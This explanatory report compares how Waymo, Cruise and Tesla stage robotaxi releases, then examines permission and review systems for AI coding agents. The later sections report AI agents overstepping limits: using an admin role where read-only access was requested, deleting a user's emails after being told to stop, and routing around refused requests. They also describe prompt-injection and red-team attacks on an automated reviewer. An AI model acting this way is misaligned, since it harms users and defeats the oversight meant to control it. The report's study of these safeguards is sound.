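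Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts, but they cannot check its readiness reviews. Waymo publishes its methods but not its full safety case, and it does not say how many candidates have failed a review. Its main crash figures also combine every software version since driverless service began, because smaller groups would give less certain results. A recent version could therefore be worse than the average for some time before the total showed it.

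### The crash record

Waymo researchers led the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The team combined crash and mileage records for 2023 with detailed traffic data, then weighted the human figures to match the places and hours in which Waymo drives.

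Human drivers crash more at night, with rates between midnight and 4 a.m. that were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends. Waymo (2026) reports that the overnight share of its fleet's driving is four times the average person's. Matching the human benchmark to where and when the fleet drives therefore raised the expected human crash rate by 41% to 71%.

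| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study. By this calculation, Waymo avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

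Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Waymo has to report very minor bumps that human drivers seldom report, so the researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Results for particular types of victim were much less certain. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from well under half the human rate to nearly four times as high.

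Estimates of the benefit, including the "82% fewer" figure, depend heavily on the benchmark used for human drivers. In San Francisco, human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues and 6.71 in Waymo's current figures. The IIHS study uses police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where it drives and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark.

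Part of the difference arises because nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had no one inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo also had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

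### Why the record cannot yet settle deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance. Waymo reports fatal crashes only in combination with serious injuries, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly one over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. Waymo was in none, but that would happen by chance about a third of the time even if its fatal crash rate were the same as theirs.

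At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's published percentages imply that its cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. If all three were fatal, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes. If none were fatal, there would be strong evidence that Waymo prevents deaths. The serious-injury figures make a benefit likely, but they can't show whether the system avoids most bad crashes while making the remaining ones deadlier.

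### Failures that crash rates miss

In Texas and Georgia, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

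NHTSA began investigating school bus incidents involving Waymo vehicles in October 2025. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December. But most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, so on 6 November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

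The incidents after the fix show that it was incomplete when Waymo declared it finished. There were more incidents than before the fix, but the rate may not have risen, because the fleet was driving much further by then. NHTSA's query is not a finding of fault, and the agency may yet conclude that later updates solved the problem.

Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the best crash statistics in the industry did not show the problem. This supports Koopman and Wagner's case for measures that reveal danger before anyone is hurt. The school districts' own records also show the value of observers outside the company.

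Other failures involved unusual conditions, as described in HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*:

- During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, cars stalled at dark traffic lights. One emergency vehicle lost 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.
- In January 2026, a car travelling at about 17 miles an hour hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether it was cautious enough.
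- In April, an empty car in San Antonio drove into floodwater. The software had recognised that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down.
- In spring, cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but more cars then entered active construction lanes in the Bay Area, and it recalled over 3,000 vehicles.

After the flood, Waymo removed high-risk roads from its service area while it worked on a fix. This was a proper demotion, because it took away the part of the operating domain where the cars had failed. The school bus case is less reassuring, because Waymo could have kept its cars off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day until it had shown that the fix worked.

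### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff when a scene is confusing. The car can accept or reject the advice, and the staff do not drive. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey in which Waymo described this arrangement and one exception, a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to two miles an hour. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

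Advice from remote workers can still be dangerous. HeadTopics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then passed it because a remote worker had wrongly told it that no children were present. The car was right to ask for help, but the mistake came from the human layer. The car would have waited if its software had been built so that no remote answer could override the bus's flashing lights.

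The San Francisco blackout exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm that a junction is safe to cross when its traffic lights are out, and the blackout caused a surge in these requests. A company that plans its staffing as if requests arrive independently will have too few people when an outage causes many cars to send them at once.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its robotaxis themselves. UA.News counts five crashes after a remote operator took control. In one the car hit a parked SUV and in another a rubbish container, both at about one mile an hour or less. In others it hit a metal fence at eight miles an hour and a construction barrier at nine. Tesla does not say how often operators take over, so the crash rate could be high or very low. Still, handing control to a person clearly doesn't by itself put a car in a safe state.

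### The crash that ended Cruise

Cruise expanded quickly in 2023. It announced its first million driverless miles in February and claimed about five million by autumn, so it had added roughly four times its earlier total, the same proportion as Waymo in 2024. On 10 August, California's utilities commission allowed it to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked it to halve its fleet there.

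On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Cruise's system did not cause the first impact and had little time to prevent the second.

Cruise was responsible for the failure that followed. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and lost track of the woman, who was underneath the car. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, so the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to seven or eight miles an hour, making her injuries worse. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, but the designers had not made the car check that nobody was trapped before it moved. A remote worker had only seconds to notice and intervene.

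The company was the next layer to fail. More than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the following day, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging themselves. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left it out too.

California's regulator also depended too much on Cruise for information. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it did not suspend Cruise's driverless permits until 24 October. The regulator could suspend permits immediately, but it lacked the facts to do so for three weeks, while cars with the same fault continued to carry passengers.

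Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the crash was probably not the only reason for the closure.

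The August demotion did not help, because halving the fleet left every remaining car with the same response to a collision.

Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. If Cruise drove five million miles, as it claimed, that is about eight crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 for human drivers around San Francisco. The comparison is crude because Cruise drove mostly in the city's busiest streets. Still, the difference was another sign that should have prompted regulators to ask questions before they gave Cruise the permit to expand, and they could have asked without knowing anything about the car's software.

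### Tesla's route

Tesla began with driver assistance in cars that people own. Its customers have driven billions of miles with systems that require them to watch the road, exposing the software to far more places than a robotaxi fleet visits. But those miles include the times when a driver prevented a crash, and the systems depend on drivers who do not always pay attention, as in the Key Largo crash that led to *Benavides v. Tesla*.

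Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff on board. It later removed them in most places and expanded to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, as Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* describes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a monitor still rides in each car because of California's permit rules. The service is therefore at different stages in different states, at least as much because of the law as because of any evidence about the cars.

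In July 2026, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 miles with nobody supervising from inside the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September it claimed a million, having added 620,000 miles in about six weeks, 1.6 times its July total. On the same day, it opened public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Because Tesla was increasing its mileage quickly while introducing a new vehicle, a later rise in the crash rate would be hard to trace to one change.

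The claim is hard to test because no crash database uses "notable" as a category. If it means that nobody was seriously injured, Waymo's benchmark for Austin gives human drivers 0.17 crashes of that severity per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have a 94% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one, and an 84% chance of covering a million. If it means that nobody was injured at all, average drivers would have a 29% chance of matching the record over 380,000 miles.

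Tesla's crash reports are more informative than the slogan, but they can't be used to calculate a crash rate either. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* mentions 43 robotaxi reports, with a median pre-crash speed of one mile an hour and a maximum of 29. Dividing 43 by the million miles would be a mistake, because some of the crashes happened with safety staff on board and the million miles exclude that driving. Tesla has not broken down its mileage by city.

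It also withheld the descriptions of four Cybercab crashes during tests with a driver in September 2026. One happened at 53 miles an hour, and one person went to hospital. These tests could show whether the car is ready for faster roads, but outsiders cannot tell what went wrong or who was at fault.

The low speeds count in Tesla's favour. A service that mostly stays off highways and closes at 10 p.m. is less likely to kill anyone while its engineers learn. The published data show that Tesla has run a small driverless service in which most reported crashes were slow, but they don't establish whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

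### Three ways of taking the same steps

| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 4 times earlier driverless mileage in 2024, falling to 0.6 times in the first half of 2026 | About 4 times between February and autumn 2023 | 1.6 times in about six weeks in 2026, with a new vehicle at the end |
| Evidence | A safety case in outline, peer-reviewed crash comparisons and an independent study | Company mileage claims and crash reports | Company mileage claims and crash reports |
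| Disclosure | Mileage by city and crash data that others can download | Left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA | No mileage by city; some crash descriptions withheld |
| Response to failure | Recalls and some restrictions on where cars drive; the school bus fix is under review | Concealment, then a national shutdown and a recall | No comparable public test yet |

The companies differ least in step size, the feature people most associate with caution. Cruise and Waymo each took a step about four times as large as all their earlier driving. But Waymo had already operated for years in Phoenix and had driven about ten times as much as Cruise had before its step, so its earlier record could have revealed rarer faults.

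Disclosure is a clearer difference between Cruise and Waymo. Cruise lost its permits partly because officials no longer believed what it told them, and they would have doubted every later claim about its software too. Regulators have so far let Waymo keep operating despite recalls, an injured child and a fix that may not have worked. Its openness may be one reason, though the injuries were also much less severe than in Cruise's case.

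Mileage is the most useful data the other companies could publish. Without it, researchers can compare only the kinds of crashes each company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA.

### How much credit staging deserves

Waymo's success does not prove that staging works, because all three companies staged their releases and there is no company that didn't to compare them with. The three also differ in many other ways. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's newest system as having 13 cameras, four lidars (which measure distance with laser light) and six radars, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo spent much longer with safety drivers, Cruise worked mostly in San Francisco, and Tesla's driverless cars entered service three years after Cruise's. Any of these differences, or luck, could explain the results. If a human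 driver had not hit a pedestrian beside a Cruise car that night, the fault might have stayed hidden for another year.

Changes within one company are easier to interpret. Waymo's yearly driverless mileage roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, while its crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. The fall could be chance, but the data would probably have shown a large increase. The cars did not become more dangerous overall as Waymo expanded into more cities, which is what a company's gates are supposed to ensure. But the software improved over the same period and might have kept the rate down even if Waymo had opened every city at once.

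Staging should also limit the harm when a fault gets through, but the evidence for this is more mixed. The fault in Cruise's cars injured one person before the company's permits were suspended, and its fleet was small enough to recall in a few weeks. Waymo had to install its fix for the school bus problem on about 3,000 cars, and the incidents continued.

Evidence about how well the gates work is missing. Waymo could publish how many software candidates it rejected in readiness reviews, what the reviewers found and how long each expansion had to wait. If reviewers had stopped a release because it misjudged school buses in simulation, that would be a direct example of a gate preventing harm. If they had never stopped a release, the good crash record would be due more to the engineers who built the car than to the people who decided when it was ready.

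## Staged permissions for AI software agents

Waymo holds a readiness review before each release, but someone working with a software agent may have to decide dozens of times a day what it can do. Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to fix its route planner. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent reads the code, edits files and runs tests. If the company allows it, the agent can also send the new version to every robot.

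### How an agent gets permission

A software agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to delete a folder, and an ordinary program around the model either carries out the command or blocks it. The model then receives the result and writes its next request. The permission check comes between the request and the action, where a robot would have its run-time guard. Engineers can calculate a robot's stopping distance, but they have no such formula for the danger of deleting a folder, which depends on what is in the folder, whether there is a backup and what the programmer wanted.

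There are four main ways to make the decision:

- With approval of each action, the program waits until the user allows or refuses the request.
- With rules set in advance, the user or the company specifies which kinds of action the program should always allow, always refuse or ask about.
- With automated review, a second AI model judges each action, and the program blocks the dangerous ones or refers them to the user.
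- With full auto-approval, every action goes ahead, although the user can still watch and interrupt.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, combines user rules, automated review and human approval. It used to ask for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026, automated review became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The user's rules apply first, and then the automated reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program automatically reduces the agent's autonomy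 slightly by going back to asking the user for approval.

Permission rules can allow much more than the people who write them realise. A programmer who is tired of approval prompts may allow the agent to run any Python program, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Claude Code therefore ignores such broad rules while automated review is on.

### The layers around an agent

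| Layer | What it determines | Example at the delivery company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the agent tries to do | It asks a question when the bug report is unclear | It misunderstands the report and doesn't ask |
| Tool permissions | What the agent is able to do | It can edit the planner's code but cannot update the robots | A password left in a file gives it more access |
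| User | Which requests go ahead, and when to interrupt | The programmer reads each command | She clicks "allow" without reading |
| Deploying organisation | Where staff may use agents, and who approves the results | A test engineer must approve every new planner | A manager exempts urgent repairs |
| Developer | The model, the default settings and the automated reviewer | It tests a new model before offering it | The new model behaves differently with the company's tools |
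| Outside auditor | Whether other people's claims are true | It tests the agent with the company's actual settings | It sees only what the company chooses to show |

People can easily mistake an instruction to a model for a limit on its tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop. If the agent's program had been unable to delete messages, they would have stayed in her inbox whether or not the model followed her instruction.

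An agent's risk depends as much on the deploying organisation's settings as on the product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe what their agents may do and to test those descriptions. It assesses each agent as the bank has set it up, because the same product carries a different risk with read-only access in a test environment than with access to live accounts.

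### Autonomy levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy for software agents by what the user does:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and share the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
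| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches and can stop it |

They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The delivery company could keep even a very capable agent at level 2 because a mistake in the route planner could put robots in front of buses.

Like the SAE levels for cars, these roles describe what the designers intended. A programmer who allows every request without reading it is acting as an observer at best, even if the designers meant them to be an approver. Hsu and colleagues try to account for this difference with their own scale from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every important action, and an agent qualifies only if records show that the approvals are genuine. If people accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, where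 it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users still approved each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

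Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

If they step in at the right moments, their trust is well founded. But the same figures could arise in other ways. People who dislike an agent stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Suppose 1,000 people try the agent and 200 of them auto-approve everything from the first day. If 120 of those 200 reach 750 sessions, but only 180 of the other 800 do, the share who auto-approve doubles from 20% to 40% (120 of 300) although nobody has become more trusting.

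Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting may explain another part of the rise. Everyone began with manual approval, so some people who wanted auto-approval all along may have taken a while to turn it on.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it looks. A user who auto-approves can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Her turns may also contain more actions. For example, if a newcomer's turns have five actions each and an experienced user's have twenty, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns means one interruption per 100 actions for the newcomer and about one per 222 for the experienced user. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

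The most important missing figure is the number of errors people failed to catch. Without it, it is unclear whether people who interrupted nine turns in a hundred caught every error or, if thirty turns went wrong, less than a third of them. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests giving the agent more freedom did not make it less useful, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

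In data from other companies' agents that use Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so most mistakes could be undone if somebody noticed them.

The agent sometimes stops on its own to ask a question, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with the delivery robots, this helps only when the agent detects that it needs help.

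### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as they accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, while the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate could be reasonable, since most commands are routine, but users apparently think harder about a plan than about a single command.

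To measure how often people miss a dangerous command, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

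Anthropic also reports that the reviewer caught 800 commands that testers missed, while testers caught only 6 that the reviewer missed. It follows that both missed 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those that it missed. Adding a tester's approval to automated review would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The two layers tended to miss the same commands, much as the robot's planner and guard missed the same obstacles when they shared a camera.

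Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who click quickly. None of the testers' own files were at risk, and programmers might be more careful with their own work. The study also comes from the company that sells the reviewer. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could refuse dangerous commands several times as often and still miss most of them.

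Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents also weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Users have their own tasks to finish while they check the agent's work, and the agent produces information faster than they can read it. They learn shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Experienced users are therefore not necessarily better supervisors, because a person could learn when to interrupt while gradually losing the ability to recognise a subtle mistake. Mitchell and colleagues base this on research on other kinds of automation and early studies of AI, and did not measure whether experienced Claude Code users were getting better or worse at supervising agents.

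Automated review reduces the number of prompts. Cursor, which makes another programming tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. After a block, the agent often finds a safer method without involving the user. However, fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the reviewer catches what the user would have caught.

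### An experiment with three permission designs

In August 2026, Yan tested three permission designs on 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the tasks. Yan calls the other 7 overreach because they went beyond the tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

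One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third set four rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
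| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs, including 94.1% with individual approval and 96.9% with automated review. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (plausible range 8 to 32 points). The difference between rules and automated review was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the writing time was included.

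The rules gave weak protection because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

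Yan cannot explain why people with written rules approved more overreach when asked than the other groups did. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked.

The automated reviewer in this experiment could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It correctly referred all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46% of them. The result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that a reviewer which blocks dangerous commands by itself does better than a person.

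The definition of overreach is also debatable. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 98 of the 109 people who saw that request approved it, and many probably thought it was a good idea. Posting publicly that the user was travelling is harder to defend, but nearly half of the rule-writers who saw that request approved it. The experiment used one scripted session, no real money and four very broad rules, so it cannot show how people would manage an agent over months or with more precise rules.

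### How practitioners make the decision

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed familiar prompts and deadlines. One had three hours to deliver some work, so he let the agent write it, tested that it ran and shipped it without reading it.

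About three-quarters of practitioners surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Most were more willing to grant permission if the agent worked in an isolated environment. These priorities are sensible, but people's accounts of their own care are unreliable. In the survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

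The interviews also revealed problems that counting approvals would miss. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Another person refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

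If the delivery company's programmer refuses to let the agent read a password file, she may mean only that file, or that the agent should not obtain the password at all. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click "approve" out of fatigue. A system that learned its rules from those clicks could permanently allow actions that someone approved only because they were tired.

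### Testing whether approvals are real

Hsu and colleagues propose two checks on approvals. An organisation would measure how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. It would also occasionally insert incorrect but harmless requests, intercept them before they ran and count how many the reviewers caught.

Rejection rates alone don't show whether reviewers are catching dangerous requests. Two programmers at the delivery company could each reject 3% of 1,000 requests, one by finding every dangerous request and the other by picking 30 at random to look diligent. If the company then gives each of them 40 planted errors over several months, and one catches 36 while the other catches 4, it can tell whose approvals provide protection. Approval times can also help, because nobody can read a long command in half a second, though a slow approval may only mean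 that the programmer was away.

The vendor's experiment used the same principle, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it could measure how well people did as a group, not whether a particular person was reliable. A company that tests its own staff needs to give each person more cases and keep staff from learning to recognise them, as with the planted recordings for the robots' supervisor.

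If the programmers fail the test, the company can give them fewer and more important decisions, or remove the agent's ability to do anything that needs approval. It could also admit that the agent is working largely alone and produce the evidence for that level of autonomy. Without one of these changes, the approvals won't be real checks, even if the company adds another button, and the programmer's name on each one will mainly provide someone to blame.

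Hsu and colleagues do not suggest a minimum catch rate in their proposal, which is a working draft. Setting one would force organisations to decide how much a human approval is worth, which most have so far been able to avoid.

### Where software agents differ from vehicles

A robotaxi company tests its own software and decides when to release it, but the delivery company depends on a developer that may replace the model at any time. The new model may use the same tools differently, so a thousand successful repairs by the old one would be much weaker evidence of how it will perform. Hsu and colleagues propose that each organisation list in advance the changes that would cancel its claim about an agent, such as a new model that could alter tested behaviour, a more consequential kind of action or the removal of an important control.

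An agent's tasks are also open-ended. A car can steer, brake and accelerate, but an agent can write a program that does something nobody has thought of. An agent has no fixed operating domain. On Monday the delivery company's agent repairs the route planner, and on Tuesday somebody connects it to the company's email and asks it to answer the injured bus passenger's lawyer. The new task has almost nothing in common with the old one, yet nobody had to apply for a permit. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance alone and expect the list to grow.

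An organisation can create an operating domain by restricting the agent's tools. If the agent works on a copy of the planner's code, with no email and no connection to the robots, the copy confines it as the fence did on the campus. A company can make another copy in seconds, undo most changes and repeat a task exactly, so it can let an agent make mistakes that would be unacceptable on a street.

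Claude Code's automated review was introduced in stages. Anthropic's own staff used it first, then other customers could choose it, and then it became the default for individuals and teams, while large organisations had more time to consider it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen the reviewer across its products, but the published test results cover only Claude Code. Those results are only partial evidence for the wider release, because programmers can often test code before using it and restore an earlier version afterwards, whereas a sent email can't be taken back.

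### Outside checks

In 2026, some agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. Developers withdrew some access and later restored part of it. Until recently, developers mostly decided for themselves whether such access was safe, and most outside checks are still voluntary.

Developers can hire outsiders to test their products. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's automated reviewer and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. Apollo retested it on both the shared attacks and others it had kept secret, and the reviewer's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a safeguard, because Anthropic could not prepare for the secret attacks.

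Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with automated review. Attempts at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of similar attacks succeed. The limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

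Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepts that automated review is better than constant approval but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper program that secretly copies the user's data. He doubts any reviewer could recognise the attack, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

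Evaluators embedded in a developer would have a closer view than testers hired for two weeks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. No law requires either company to keep its promise. How much the evaluators can achieve will depend on whether they can choose what to examine, publish their findings and delay a release.

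Illinois has a law on outside audits of AI developers. The companies it covers cannot simply withdraw when the findings become embarrassing, as they could from a voluntary arrangement. The audit could still become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did, if auditors only check that the company followed its own procedures.

Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for organisations that use agents. At the lowest level, the organisation describes its agent. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The scheme is voluntary. American banks are also under no pressure from the main federal guidance on model risk, because regulators excluded AI agents from it in April 2026.

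An audit of the developer would not reveal that the delivery company had left the robots' password in a file. Someone has to check the company's own settings to find that, and check them again when the developer changes the model or a programmer gives the agent a new tool.
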